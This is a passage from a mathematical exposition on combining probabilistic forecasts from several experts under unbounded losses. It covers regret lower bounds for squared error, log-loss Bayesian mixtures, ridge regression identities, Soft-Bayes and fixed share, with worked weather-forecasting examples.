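| 20 | 400 | 200.9 | 19.4 |

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a score robust if it stays bounded as the outcome moves away from the forecast. By this definition, neither log loss nor CRPS is robust. Log loss grows quadratically for a Gaussian forecast but only linearly, like CRPS, for a Laplace forecast, because the Laplace density falls off more slowly.

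A single far-off outcome can decide which expert counts as the best in hindsight. Bolin and Wallin compare two models that each forecast two quantities. For the first quantity, both models forecast a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1, and the outcome is exactly 0. For the second, they forecast means of 5 and 4.9, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.85, and the outcome is 0.5, more than five standard deviations from both means. The first model is much better on the first quantity, and the two are about equally wrong on the second. Yet the second model has the lower total loss, 12.77 against 12.83 for log loss and 3.94 against 4.05 for CRPS, because it was slightly less wrong about the outlier.

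One way to get a guarantee is to change the loss. Bolin and Wallin replace the distance |x − y| in the formula for CRPS with the smaller of |x − y| and a constant c, and prove that the result is still a proper score. This capped CRPS always lies between 0 and c. It is also convex in the forecast distribution, so the general bound from Hoeffding's lemma applies to the mixture of the experts' distributions, with B = c and no condition on the outcomes. For c = 10 °C, ten experts and 1,000 days, the regret is at most 339 °C. But the capped score doesn't distinguish between a forecast that misses by much more than c and one that misses by even more, so it doesn't suit someone who cares about extreme errors.

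### Two experts and one large outcome

Now let the outcomes be arbitrary. Expert A always forecasts −1 and expert B always forecasts +1, and the loss is squared error. Whatever the learner forecasts, its forecast x is either at most 0 or at least 0. If x ≤ 0, let the outcome be some M ≥ 1. The learner's loss is (M − x)², which is at least M², and B's loss is (M − 1)². The regret in this one round is therefore at least

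M² − (M − 1)² = 2M − 1.

If x > 0, the outcome −M has the same effect. The regret is at least 1,999 for M = 1,000 and grows without limit as M increases. Therefore, no learner can guarantee a fixed regret bound, even for two experts whose forecasts never change and differ by only 2.

The expected regret is again at least 2M − 1 even if the opponent cannot see the learner's forecast. If a fair coin decides whether the outcome is M or −M, the learner's expected loss is M² + x², while the better expert's loss is always (M − 1)².

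Gaussian outcomes are less hostile, but the regret still has to grow with their variance. Let the outcomes be independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and keep the same two experts. The learner's expected loss is at least σ² per round, since it cannot know the outcome in advance. If S is the sum of the T outcomes, the better expert's total loss is the sum of the squared outcomes plus T − 2|S|. The expected value of |S| is σ√(2T/π), so the learner's expected regret is at least

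2σ√(2T/π) − T.

This lower bound is largest at T = 2σ²/π, where it equals 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ². With σ = 10, every learner has an expected regret of at least 63 after 64 rounds. The bound falls for larger T because always forecasting 0 beats both experts in the long run. A guarantee for Gaussian outcomes therefore has to depend on σ.

Mayo, Hadiji and van Erven (2022), in *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses*, prove a related lower bound for a learner that competes with the best constant forecast in hindsight. If outcomes can be as large as Y, the learner's worst-case regret is at least of order Y² ln T. They also give an algorithm that matches this rate without knowing Y in advance. Its regret bound depends on the square of the largest outcome so far, so the bound is not fixed in advance either.

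### Squared error is not mixable on the whole line

The same pair of experts shows why the fast squared-error bound cannot survive on the whole line. Let them forecast −a and a with equal weights. If the outcome is y, the mix loss works out to

y² + a² − (1/η) ln cosh(2ηay),

where cosh(u) = (e^u + e^(−u))/2. Mixability requires a forecast whose loss is at most this for every y. By symmetry, suppose that the learner forecasts x ≤ 0. If the outcome is M > 0, the learner loses at least M², so mixability would require

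ln cosh(2ηaM) ≤ ηa².

The left-hand side grows without limit as M grows, while the right-hand side is fixed, so the condition fails for every learning rate η > 0 once M is large enough. Lowering η only raises the value of M at which this happens. With a = 1, the condition fails once M exceeds 2.27 for η = 0.1, 7.08 for η = 0.01 and 22.4 for η = 0.001.

As the experts move closer together (a → 0), the condition tends to M² ≤ 1/(2η). So if the outcomes range over [−Y, Y], no η above 1/(2Y²) can work. The rate from the previous section equals this limit, so it cannot be improved.

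A regret bound can depend on the range of the outcomes even when it doesn't depend on the size of the forecasts. *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) studies linear regression in which the learner knows the set of inputs in advance, but not their order. Its regret bound for squared error doesn't depend on the size of the inputs or of the best coefficients, but it still contains m², where m is a bound on the outcomes.

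Mixability requires a good forecast under every outcome, which is a strong condition when outcomes are random. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) defines a weaker property, stochastic mixability, in which the learner's loss must be no higher than the mix loss only in expectation, for every distribution in some class. This is enough to prove an expected regret of at most (ln N)/η without assuming bounded losses. Squared error can therefore have fast rates for Gaussian outcomes under a probability model, even though it has none for arbitrary outcomes.

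### Losses that dwarf all earlier ones

A regret of 2M − 1 is small relative to the better expert's own loss of (M − 1)². However, V'yugin (2011) shows in *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using Follow the Perturbed Leader* that even the weaker guarantee that regret becomes negligible relative to the size of the losses is impossible in general.

In V'yugin's setting the experts simply incur losses, and the learner picks one expert at random each round, with probabilities that it sets itself. Its expected loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. Dividing the regret by the number of rounds makes little sense when losses have no bound, so V'yugin divides it by the *volume* of the game,

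v_t = v_0 + (the largest absolute loss in round 1) + … + (the largest absolute loss in round t),

where v_0 is a non-negative constant. The *scaled fluctuation* is the share of the volume that comes from the latest round, (v_t − v_{t−1})/v_t. If the largest loss is 1 in every round and v_0 = 0, the volume is just the number of rounds and the scaled fluctuation is 1/t.

For any learner and any ε between 0 and 1, V'yugin constructs losses for two experts. The volume v_t starts at v_0 = 1 and grows each round by the larger of the two losses. In round t, the expert the learner is more likely to pick gets a loss of 4v_{t−1}/ε, and the other gets 0. The learner's expected loss in that round is at least 2v_{t−1}/ε, half of the large loss. One expert has no loss in round t, so the better expert's total is at most v_{t−1}. The expected regret is therefore at least (2/ε − 1)v_{t−1}. Since v_t = (1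 + 4/ε)v_{t−1}, this is at least (1 − ε)/2 of the volume.

For ε = 0.5, each large loss is eight times the volume so far:

| Round | Volume before | Large loss | Learner's expected loss, at least | Volume after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 72 | 36 | 81 |
| 3 | 81 | 648 | 324 | 729 |

A learner that always gives the experts equal probabilities has an expected loss of 364 over these three rounds. If ties go against expert A, then A takes every large loss and B loses nothing, so the regret is 364, half the volume. A learner that starts with equal probabilities and then follows the expert with the smaller total loses 4, 72 and 648. The better expert loses 72 in total, so the regret is 652, about 90% of the volume. Keeping the probabilities equal gives lower regret than following the leader, but no learner can get the regret below a third of the volume.

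The same construction works for squared error, where the learner may issue any forecast instead of picking an expert. Let the two experts' forecasts lie √(4v_{t−1}/ε) apart and the outcome equal whichever is farther from the learner's forecast. One expert then loses nothing and the other loses 4v_{t−1}/ε. The learner misses by at least half the distance between the experts, so it loses at least v_{t−1}/ε. For ε = 0.5, its regret is always at least a ninth of the volume.

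Such sequences have to grow exponentially. For ε = 0.5, the loss in round 10 is 3.1 billion. By contrast, when losses are squared Gaussian errors, independent and with standard deviation σ, the volume grows by at least σ² per round on average, while the largest single loss grows only like ln T. With one such expert, the largest loss is typically about 1% of the volume after 1,000 rounds and about 0.0025% after a million. The scaled fluctuation tends to zero, so V'yugin's lower bound does not apply.

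V'yugin also gives an algorithm whose regret becomes negligible relative to the volume when the scaled fluctuation stays below a known function that tends to zero. This condition allows losses that grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than exponentially. V'yugin left open whether an algorithm can do the same without knowing that function in advance.

Under log loss, an expert can recreate the bad case even when the outcomes are Gaussian. If it divides its reported standard deviation by 3 every round while its errors stay the same size, its expected log loss grows about ninefold per round, as fast as the volume in the table. This would greatly increase the average of the experts' losses, but a mixture of their densities has regret of at most ln N under log loss, whatever the experts report.

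### Unbounded losses with regret that grows more slowly than T

Some unbounded losses still allow a guarantee for arbitrary outcomes. Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2007), in *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability*, call a loss weakly mixable if some learner can keep its regret against two experts below a function f(T) that grows more slowly than T, written o(T), on every sequence. They work under three conditions:

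- There are only finitely many possible outcomes.
- The set of allowed forecasts is compact, which means roughly that it has no missing endpoints and does not run off to infinity, and the loss is continuous in the forecast.
- The loss may be infinite, but any forecast that risks an infinite loss has forecasts arbitrarily close to it that do not.

Under these conditions a loss is weakly mixable exactly when it is convex in the following sense: for any two forecasts with finite losses, there is a single forecast whose loss is at most the average of theirs, whichever outcome occurs. Log loss, squared error and absolute error with two outcomes are all convex in this sense. Guessing one of two outcomes, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, is not, because the average loss of the two guesses is always 1/2, while either guess alone has a loss of 1 on one of the outcomes. When a loss is not convex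 in this sense, every learner's regret grows in proportion to T on some sequence.

When losses are bounded, exponential weights with a learning rate that falls like 1/√t has regret at most 2L√(T ln N), where L is the largest possible loss, T is the number of rounds and N is the number of experts. This guarantee fails when losses are unbounded, because one expert's loss can be large enough to make the weighted average loss arbitrarily large, even if that expert has a tiny weight. The learner can then fall behind another expert by any amount.

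Kalnishkan and Vyugin get around this by trimming the experts' forecasts. For every ε > 0 there is a finite number L such that the learner can replace any forecast with one whose loss never exceeds L and is at most ε worse for any outcome. Combining the trimmed forecasts gives

regret ≤ 2L√(T ln N) + εT.

The second term is proportional to T, so the learner has to lower ε in stages and restart the algorithm on longer and longer blocks of rounds. The paper shows how to choose the blocks so that total regret is o(T).

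An example has two outcomes and a positive number x as the forecast. The loss is x if the first outcome occurs and 1/x if the second does. Kalnishkan and Vyugin show that this loss is convex but not mixable, so constant regret is impossible. If the learner moves every forecast into the interval from ε to 1/ε, no loss exceeds 1/ε and none rises by more than ε. The regret is then at most 2√(T ln N)/ε + εT. With the best ε for a known T, this becomes

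regret ≤ 2√2 · T^(3/4) · (ln N)^(1/4).

For two experts, the bound per round is about 0.26 after 10,000 rounds and 0.026 after 100 million.

Trimming works because large losses in these games come from extreme forecasts, which the learner can moderate. With squared error on the whole line, an extreme outcome can make any forecast's loss arbitrarily large, so no finite L exists. The learner also cannot guarantee o(T) regret against the experts at −1 and +1, because for any f(T) fixed in advance, a large enough outcome in round T pushes the regret above f(T).

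## Scoring densities by log loss and forecasting with a mixture

Under squared error, one extreme outcome can give any point forecast a much larger loss than the better of two experts. A learner that forecasts a density can avoid this by giving some weight to every value that any expert considers possible. Under log loss, the resulting regret bound holds for all forecasts and outcomes, however large the losses.

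### The ln N bound

The learner starts with weights p_{1,i} = 1/N and forecasts the Bayesian mixture

f_t(y) = Σ_i p_{t,i} f_{t,i}(y),

where f_{t,i} is expert i's density. After seeing the outcome, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

p_{t+1,i} = p_{t,i} f_{t,i}(y_t) / f_t(y_t).

Expert i's log loss is l_{t,i} = −ln f_{t,i}(y_t), so f_{t,i}(y_t) = exp(−l_{t,i}). Bayes' rule is therefore the same as exponential weights with η = 1, as lecture notes from Princeton University point out. The learner's own loss is

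−ln f_t(y_t) = −ln Σ_i p_{t,i} exp(−l_{t,i}),

which is exactly the mix loss for η = 1, whatever the outcome. Unlike with squared error and CRPS, the learner needs no known range.

The total mix loss telescopes as before, so after T rounds the learner's total loss is

−ln [ (1/N) Σ_i exp(−L_{T,i}) ],

where L_{T,i} is expert i's total loss. With η = 1, the earlier bound on the total mix loss gives

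learner's total loss ≤ L* + ln N.

Here L* is the best expert's total loss. The average of N numbers is at most the largest, so the learner's total loss is at least L*. The regret of a Bayesian mixture lies between 0 and ln N. It is 0 when all experts have the same total loss and close to ln N when one expert's total loss is far below the others'.

The proof requires only that, in every round, at least one expert gives the outcome a positive density. Gaussian densities are positive everywhere, so any s > 0 satisfies this condition. The experts may be biased or copy each other, and their losses may be negative. The learner doesn't need to know T or tune a learning rate. If it starts from unequal weights, its regret against expert i is at most ln(1/p_{1,i}).

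For ten experts the bound is 2.3 over the whole sequence, and for a thousand it is 6.9. Equivalently, the learner's density for the whole sequence of outcomes is at least 1/N of the best expert's.

### An outcome far from both experts

Let expert A always forecast N(−1, 1) and expert B always forecast N(1, 1), and let the first outcome be 10. With equal weights, the log losses are:

| Forecast | Log loss |
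|---|---|
| Expert A | 61.42 |
| Expert B | 41.42 |
| Average of the two losses | 51.42 |
| Bayesian mixture | 42.11 |

The mixture's density at 10 is half of B's density plus a negligible contribution from A, so its loss is about ln 2 more than B's. If the outcome were M, the average of A's and B's losses would exceed B's loss by M, but the mixture's loss would exceed B's by less than ln 2. Under squared error with the same two means, for any point forecast, an outcome of magnitude M can make its loss at least 2M − 1 greater than the better forecaster's.

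After this round A's weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Such small weights are harmless in theory but can cause errors on a computer. *Bayesian Ensembling* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2025) warns that numerical underflow can make the weights collapse onto the wrong model and never recover. In standard double precision, an expert's weight is rounded to zero once its total loss exceeds the leader's by about 745. The learner can avoid the problem by storing the total losses and subtracting the smallest of them before computing the weights.

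### Infinitely many Gaussian experts

*Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (Zhdanov and Vovk, 2009) extends the argument to infinitely many experts. In each round the learner first sees a vector x_t of n numbers, such as the forecasts of n weather models. Each coefficient vector θ defines an expert that forecasts N(θ′x_t, s²), where θ′x_t is the sum of the inputs weighted by the coefficients, and s is known and the same for all experts. The initial weights are Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance s²/a for each coefficient, so increasing a gives more weight to experts with coefficients near 0.

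No single θ has a positive initial weight, so ln(1/p_{1,i}) is infinite. The total loss is still minus the logarithm of an average, but the average is now an integral that can be computed exactly.

In the simplest case n = 1 and x_t = 1 in every round, so expert θ always forecasts N(θ, s²). The initial weight density times exp(−L_T(θ)), where L_T(θ) is the expert's total loss, is a constant times exp(−W(θ)/(2s²)), with

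W(θ) = Σ_t (y_t − θ)² + aθ² = W_min + (T + a)(θ − θ*)².

Here θ* is the value that minimises W. Integrating over θ gives a factor √(2πs²/(T + a)), and the initial weights contribute √(a/(2πs²)). Their product is √(a/(T + a)). Taking minus the logarithm gives

L_T = min_θ [ L_T(θ) + aθ²/(2s²) ] + ½ ln(1 + T/a).

This is an equality for every sequence of outcomes. With a = 1, the last term is 3.5 after 1,000 rounds and 6.9 after a million. The term grows like ½ ln T because, after T rounds, only the experts within about s/√T of the best one still have much weight, and their share of the initial weight was proportional to 1/√T.

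The formula holds in a one-round example with s = a = 1 and an outcome of 10. The learner forecasts N(0, 2) and has a loss of 26.27. The expert with the smallest sum of loss and penalty is θ = 5, whose loss of 13.42 and penalty of 12.5 add up to 25.92. Adding ½ ln 2 = 0.35 gives 26.27, the learner's loss.

For general inputs, let A_{t−1} be the matrix aI + x_1x_1′ + … + x_{t−1}x_{t−1}′, and let d_t = x_t′A_{t−1}^{−1}x_t. Zhdanov and Vovk show that the mixture over all θ is itself a Gaussian, with variance s²(1 + d_t). Its mean ŷ_t is the forecast of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of a times the sum of squared coefficients. The full method is Bayesian ridge regression, and running it requires only matrix updates. Its total log loss is

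L_T = min_θ [ L_T(θ) + a‖θ‖²/(2s²) ] + ½ ln det( I + (1/a) Σ_t x_t x_t′ ).

If no input exceeds X in absolute value, the last term is at most

(n/2) ln(1 + TX²/a).

Suppose the inputs are three weather models' forecasts, written as departures of at most 10 °C from the seasonal average, with a = 1 and s = 1.5 °C. After 1,000 days, the last term is at most 17.3. The penalty for putting all the weight on one model is 0.2, so the learner loses at most 17.5 more than the best single model. A similar bound holds against every other linear combination of the three models, including those with negative coefficients. A learner that mixed only the three models would lose at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more than the best of them.

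For a fixed θ, the regret bound is the same whatever the outcomes are. But the best θ depends on the outcomes, so large outcomes can make the penalty large. If every outcome is M and x_t = 1, the best expert has θ close to M, and the learner may fall behind it by about aM²/(2s²).

*An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Zhdanov and Kalnishkan, 2018) gives a probabilistic proof of a result that holds for every sequence. The proof uses the Gaussian model only to calculate an integral. The paper treats kernel regression, which replaces linear functions with a much richer class. The extra loss under log loss becomes ½ ln det(I + K/a), where K is the matrix of similarities between the inputs. For the common Gaussian kernel and independent Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the expected log determinant grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1). But for a kernel that treats all distinct inputs as unrelated,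 the extra loss is (T/2) ln(1 + 1/a). This grows in proportion to T, so the guarantee is useless even though the equality still holds.

Under stronger assumptions, the regret can grow even more slowly. *Eventually LIL Regret*, a 2025 paper, proves that a sub-Gaussian mixture (one whose components have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's) has regret of order ln ln T with probability one on unbounded random data.

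The requirement of one known s is easier to relax, because the learner can run a separate regression for each of several values of s and treat them as experts in a finite mixture. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) does this for Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian form of kernel regression. It mixes experts with different noise levels and different bandwidths, which set how quickly the fitted function may vary. For T rounds the theory uses about log₂ T bandwidths, so 1,000 rounds need ten experts, which adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the regret bound. In simulations with three regression functions and a known noise level, the mixture's average log loss stayed close to that of the best fixed bandwidth.

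### The squared-error version needs a bound again

In Bayesian ridge regression, the learner's log loss in round t is

½ ln(2πs²(1 + d_t)) + (y_t − ŷ_t)²/(2s²(1 + d_t)).

The product of the factors 1 + d_t equals the determinant in the identity for the total log loss. The logarithms on the two sides therefore cancel, and multiplying by 2s² leaves Zhdanov and Vovk's identity for ridge regression:

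Σ_t (y_t − ŷ_t)²/(1 + d_t) = min_θ [ Σ_t (y_t − θ′x_t)² + a‖θ‖² ].

This also holds for every sequence, and s has dropped out. It looks like a regret bound for squared error with no limit on the outcomes, but the left-hand side divides each squared error by 1 + d_t. To recover the learner's actual loss, one has to add back the part of each squared error that the division removed, which is

(y_t − ŷ_t)² d_t/(1 + d_t).

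When x_t = 1 and a = 1, d_t is 1/t, so the share of the squared error that is removed shrinks over time. The amount removed can still be arbitrarily large, because the squared error has no limit. Suppose the first 99 outcomes are 0 and the hundredth is 1,000. The learner's forecast for the hundredth is 0, so its loss is 1,000,000, while the right-hand side of the identity is 990,099. The difference is 9,901, and it would be a hundred times larger if the hundredth outcome were 10,000.

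If the learner knows that all outcomes lie between −Y and Y, it can clip its forecasts to that interval. No squared error then exceeds 4Y². Since d/(1 + d) ≤ ln(1 + d), the total that has to be added back is at most

4Y² ln det( I + (1/a) Σ_t x_t x_t′ ) ≤ 4Y² n ln(1 + TX²/a).

With x_t = 1, a = 1, Y = 10 and 1,000 rounds, this is about 2,760. Dividing by 2s² with s = 1 converts it to the scale of log loss and gives 1,380. The corresponding term under log loss is 3.5, with no condition on the outcomes.

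The constant 4 can be improved. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, which adds the current input x_t to the matrix before it forecasts, has the same bound with Y² in place of 4Y². Zhdanov and Vovk report that no method can have a constant below 1 and that clipped ridge regression cannot have one below about 2.16. According to Zhdanov and Kalnishkan, the 2.16 limit depends on allowing unbounded inputs.

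Without a bound on the outcomes, Zhdanov and Vovk prove a weaker guarantee. If no input vector is longer than Z, then

Σ_t (y_t − ŷ_t)² ≤ (1 + Z²/a) min_θ [ Σ_t (y_t − θ′x_t)² + a‖θ‖² ].

With Gaussian noise, the best expert's total loss grows linearly in T, so for a fixed a the factor allows the regret to grow linearly too. If T is known in advance, setting a = √T reduces the excess loss over any fixed expert θ to order √T, as long as the average squared error of θ stays bounded.

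### Competing with the best fixed mixture

The ln N bound compares the learner with single experts. In the example with A and B, suppose the second outcome is −10. The last row of the table shows Soft-Bayes, a method explained below, with η = 0.018.

| Forecast | Loss on day 1 | Loss on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 61.42 | 41.42 | 102.84 |
| Expert B | 41.42 | 61.42 | 102.84 |
| Bayesian mixture | 42.11 | 60.73 | 102.84 |
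| Equal weights on both days | 42.11 | 42.11 | 84.22 |
| Soft-Bayes | 42.11 | 42.13 | 84.24 |

After day 1 the Bayesian mixture has almost all its weight on B, which is the wrong expert on day 2. Over the two days its regret against the best expert is 0, but its log loss is 18.6 higher than that of a mixture that never changes its weights. If the outcomes keep alternating, this difference grows by another 18.6 every two days.

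Bayes' rule is the right way to combine models if one of them generated the data. Otherwise, Waxman and colleagues write, its forecasts can be arbitrarily worse than those from some other set of weights. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) proposes choosing the weights that give the mixture the best log score on held-out data. Waxman and colleagues adapt this method to sequential data and show that the problem is then the same as online portfolio selection. Each expert corresponds to a stock, and the density the expert gives to the outcome corresponds to the stock's return that day. In every case they tested, the adapted method had a better log score than online Bayesian averaging.

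The best-known portfolio method, Cover's Universal Portfolio, is a Bayesian mixture. It treats every possible fixed mixture of the N experts as an expert and averages over all of them. Its regret against the best fixed mixture is of order N ln T, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* that this rate is the best possible. The method does not need bounded losses, but its average is an integral over all sets of weights, which takes a lot of computation. Newer methods avoid the integral, but those that reach the same rate still need much more computation per round than a simple update of N weights.

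Soft-Bayes, by Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), is such a simple update. The learner again forecasts a mixture of the experts' densities, but changes the weights by

p_{t+1,i} = p_{t,i} [ 1 − η + η f_{t,i}(y_t)/f_t(y_t) ],

with η between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a smaller η slows it down. If T is known and η/(1 − η) = √(ln N/(NT)), the regret against the best fixed mixture is at most

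2√(TN ln N) + ln N

for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes.

The largest loss does not appear in this bound for two reasons. The update depends only on the ratio of each expert's density to the mixture's, so an outcome that is equally unlikely under all the experts leaves the weights unchanged. Each expert also keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of its weight in each round, however badly it does.

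The proof uses both facts. Let g_t be the density forecast by a fixed mixture with weights q_i. Orseau and colleagues show that

ln(g_t(y_t)/f_t(y_t)) ≤ (1/η) Σ_i q_i ln(p_{t+1,i}/p_{t,i}) + max_i ln(p_{t+1,i}/p_{t,i}) − ln(1 − η).

The left-hand side is the regret in one round. Summed over the rounds, the first term on the right telescopes to at most (ln N)/η. The second is harder, because the expert with the largest ratio may differ from round to round. Adding the log ratios of the other N − 1 experts makes this term telescope too. Each of these ratios is at least 1 − η, so adding them costs at most −ln(1 − η) per expert and round. The telescoped sum is at most zero because the product of the weights is largest when they are equal, as they are at the start. The regret is therefore at most

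(ln N)/η − NT ln(1 − η),

and the chosen η gives the bound.

Other fast updates lack this protection. The exponentiated gradient method multiplies each weight by exp(η f_{t,i}(y_t)/f_t(y_t)) and rescales. If an expert with a tiny weight gives a much higher density than the others, the ratio in the exponent can be in the millions, and that expert then gets nearly all the weight. Orseau and colleagues construct a sequence on which the regret of this method grows almost in proportion to T for any learning rate. Under Soft-Bayes, one round can raise an expert's weight by at most η.

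For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the Soft-Bayes regret bound against the best fixed mixture is 306, or 0.31 per round. The Bayesian mixture's bound against the best single expert is 2.3, so the best fixed mixture may have to beat that expert by about 0.3 per round before the Soft-Bayes guarantee is stronger. Against a single expert, the Soft-Bayes bound is (ln N)/η, which is 154 here. A learner that doesn't know which comparator will matter can run both methods and combine their densities in a Bayesian mixture, which loses at most ln 2 more than the better method.

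Soft-Bayes also works when T is unknown. The learning rate then falls like 1/√t, and after each round the learner moves the weights slightly back towards their starting values. The leading term of the bound becomes √2 times as large.

### When the best expert changes

Moving the weights back towards equality also helps when different experts are best at different times. In the version known as fixed share, the learner applies Bayes' rule, then multiplies every weight by 1 − α and adds α/N to each, so no weight can fall below α/N. With α = 0.01 in the example above, A's weight after day 1 is 0.005 instead of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the learner's loss on day 2 falls from 60.73 to 46.72.

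Jun and Ohn prove that, for log loss and α ≤ ½, the regret of fixed share against the best expert over any interval of length I is at most

ln(N/α) + 2αI.

The first term arises because the expert's weight at the start of the interval may be as low as α/N, and the second because the expert loses a little weight every round. Adding the bounds for all the intervals gives a bound against a sequence of experts. With ten experts, 1,000 days, α = 1/1,000 and a comparator that switches three times, there are four intervals, so the bound is 4 ln 10,000 + 2, or about 39.

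Jun and Ohn's experts are Bayesian learners, each with a probability distribution over the parameters of a model. They score such an expert in two ways. The *mean loss* is the expected loss of a parameter drawn from its distribution. The *annealed loss* is −(1/η) ln E[exp(−η × loss)], with the expectation taken inside the logarithm. When the underlying loss is log loss and η = 1, the annealed loss is the log loss of the expert's predictive density. Only the bounds for the mean loss restrict the size of the losses:

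| Loss | Regret bound | Condition on the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Annealed, no sharing | (ln N)/η | none |
| Annealed, fixed share, any interval | (1/η)(ln(N/α) + 2αI) | none |
| Mean, fixed share, any interval | the line above, plus η times a sum of squared losses | non-negative |
| Mean, with regret of order √(I ln(NI)) | order √(I ln(NI)) | at most a known B |

The annealed bounds need no condition because exp(−η × annealed loss) is linear in the expert's distribution, so the annealed loss of a mixture of distributions equals the mix loss. For the mean loss, the learner's loss is the average of the experts' losses, which can be far above the mix loss. The best η for the third bound depends on the squared losses over the whole interval, so the learner cannot compute it in advance. In their experiments, Jun and Ohn estimate it from the previous 100 rounds.

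The annealed bounds apply to squared error too, which seems to contradict the impossibility of such a bound on the whole line. But for a Gaussian distribution over the forecast, with mean m and variance v, the annealed squared error is

(1/(2η)) ln(1 + 2ηv) + (y − m)²/(1 + 2ηv).

Apart from a constant, this is 1/η times the log loss of a Gaussian forecast with mean m and variance v + 1/(2η). The learner is therefore effectively scored by log loss rather than by the squared error of a single number.

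The best *mixture* may also change over time. Zhang and colleagues combine Cover's method with fixed share. The combined method's regret against a sequence of mixtures that changes its weights S times is of order N(S + 1) ln(NT), again without a bound on the losses. For weights that drift gradually, they define the total drift P as the sum of the absolute changes in the weights and prove that no learner can guarantee regret below order √(NTP), as long as this is at most T. The sequences that force this much regret involve experts that are rarely right. The comparison mixture gives some of them a tiny weight and the others none, and the learner has to find out repeatedly which ones currently have weight.

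### What a small regret leaves open

If every expert is overconfident, the Bayesian mixture will be bad too, because its total loss is never lower than the best expert's. Suppose ten experts all have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1 °C but report s = 1/3 °C. Each loses on average 2.9 more per day than if it reported s = 1 °C, or about 2,900 more over 1,000 days. The mixture's regret of at most 2.3 is measured relative to the best of these experts, so it does not reduce this loss.

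The learner can fix this without the experts' cooperation by adding two copies of each of the ten, with the same mean but with s doubled in one and quadrupled in the other. A copy with s = 4/3 °C loses only 0.07 more per day than an honest forecast. The mixture now has 30 experts, so its expected excess loss over an honest forecast is at most 69 + ln 30, or about 72, over the 1,000 days.

The mean of the mixture has no matching guarantee for squared error. Suppose expert A is 1 °C too warm every day and reports a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, while expert B is 2 °C too warm and reports 2 °C. Their daily log losses are 48.6 and 2.1, so after one day the mixture puts virtually all its weight on B. The mixture's log-loss regret never exceeds ln 2. But A's daily squared error is 1 and B's is 4, so after that the squared-error regret of the mixture's mean grows by about 3 every day and reaches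 298 after 100 days. Jun and Ohn show that the guarantee carries over to the mean when the loss is exp-concave, but squared error is not exp-concave on the whole real line.

Jun and Ohn compare ways of weighting experts in a small experiment. When the outcomes are Gaussian around a fixed value, weighting experts by the squared error of their means gives the lowest regret for point forecasts, even though the predictive distribution is poor. When the outcomes jump between two values, weighting by annealed loss is more robust and keeps the forecast distribution wider.

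The ln N bound applies only to the total loss, so the mixture's loss on a single day can still be very large. Suppose two experts both forecast a mean of 20 °C, one with s = 0.1 and the other with s = 1, and the outcome is exactly 20 °C for 100 days. The narrow forecast's loss is 2.3 lower than the wide one's every day, so it ends up with nearly all the weight. On day 101 the outcome is 23 °C, and the wide expert loses 5.4, the narrow one 449 and the mixture 236. The mixture's total for the 101 days is 98.0, only ln 2 above the wide expert's 97.3, because the mixture had built up a large lead over the wide expert in the first 100 days. With fixed share and α = 0.01, the loss on day 101 would be 10.6, but the loss over the first 100 days would be slightly higher.

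Reported standard deviations close to zero cause a different problem when outcomes are rounded. Suppose a station records temperatures to the nearest 0.1 °C and an expert always forecasts 20.0 °C with s = 0.000001. If the recorded temperature is exactly 20.0 on one day in twenty, a mixture that gives this expert 5% of the weight has a log loss of −9.9 on those days. On the other days, the weight on this expert adds only 0.05 to the loss. As s shrinks, the mixture's total loss falls without limit, although the expert contributes nothing useful about the weather. The learner can prevent this by scoring the probability that a forecast gives to the interval from 19.95 to 20.05 instead of the density at 20.0. A probability is at most 1, so the loss can't be negative, and the same proof gives the ln N bound.

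## When the combined forecast must itself be Gaussian

A Bayesian mixture of Gaussian forecasts can have several peaks, and software that takes one mean and one standard deviation cannot use it. Under log loss, a learner that must forecast a single Gaussian loses the ln N regret guarantee.

### The cost in one round

Let two experts forecast N(−d, 1) and N(d, 1), and let the outcome be either −d or d. In both cases one expert's mean is exactly right, and its log loss is ½ ln 2π. If the learner forecasts N(m, s²), its average loss over the two possible outcomes is

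½ ln(2πs²) + (m² + d²)/(2s²),

because (d − m)² and (d + m)² average to m² + d². This is smallest at m = 0 and s = d, where it exceeds ½ ln 2π by ln d + ½. The larger of the two losses is at least the average, so whatever Gaussian the learner chooses, one of the two outcomes makes it lose at least

ln d + ½

more than the better expert. For d = 10 this is 2.8, while the equal-weight mixture never loses more than ln 2 = 0.69 beyond the better expert. The cost grows without limit as the experts move apart, so no regret bound that depends only on N and T can hold for a learner that must forecast a single Gaussian.

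With more experts, an opponent can do this over several rounds. Suppose there are eight experts and three rounds, and each expert forecasts a different one of the eight possible sequences of −d and d. Whichever sequence the opponent picks, one expert is right in all three rounds. The learner's regret is then at least 3(ln d + ½), which is about 8.4 for d = 10, while the mixture's regret is at most ln 8 ≈ 2.1.

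If the outcome can be any number, the learner also has to forecast a wide enough Gaussian. Its loss minus that of an expert with forecast N(m_i, s_i²) is

ln(s/s_i) + (y − m)²/(2s²) − (y − m_i)²/(2s_i²).

When s is smaller than s_i, this difference grows without limit as y moves away from the means. To guarantee finite regret, the learner's forecast must therefore be at least as wide as the widest expert's, and strictly wider if experts with different means tie for widest. This rule works poorly in practice because one expert reporting s = 50 °C would make every combined forecast too wide to be useful.

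### Matching the mixture's mean and variance

One way to get a single Gaussian is to compute the mixture and forecast the Gaussian with the same mean and variance:

m = Σ p_i m_i,  s² = Σ p_i s_i² + Σ p_i (m_i − m)².

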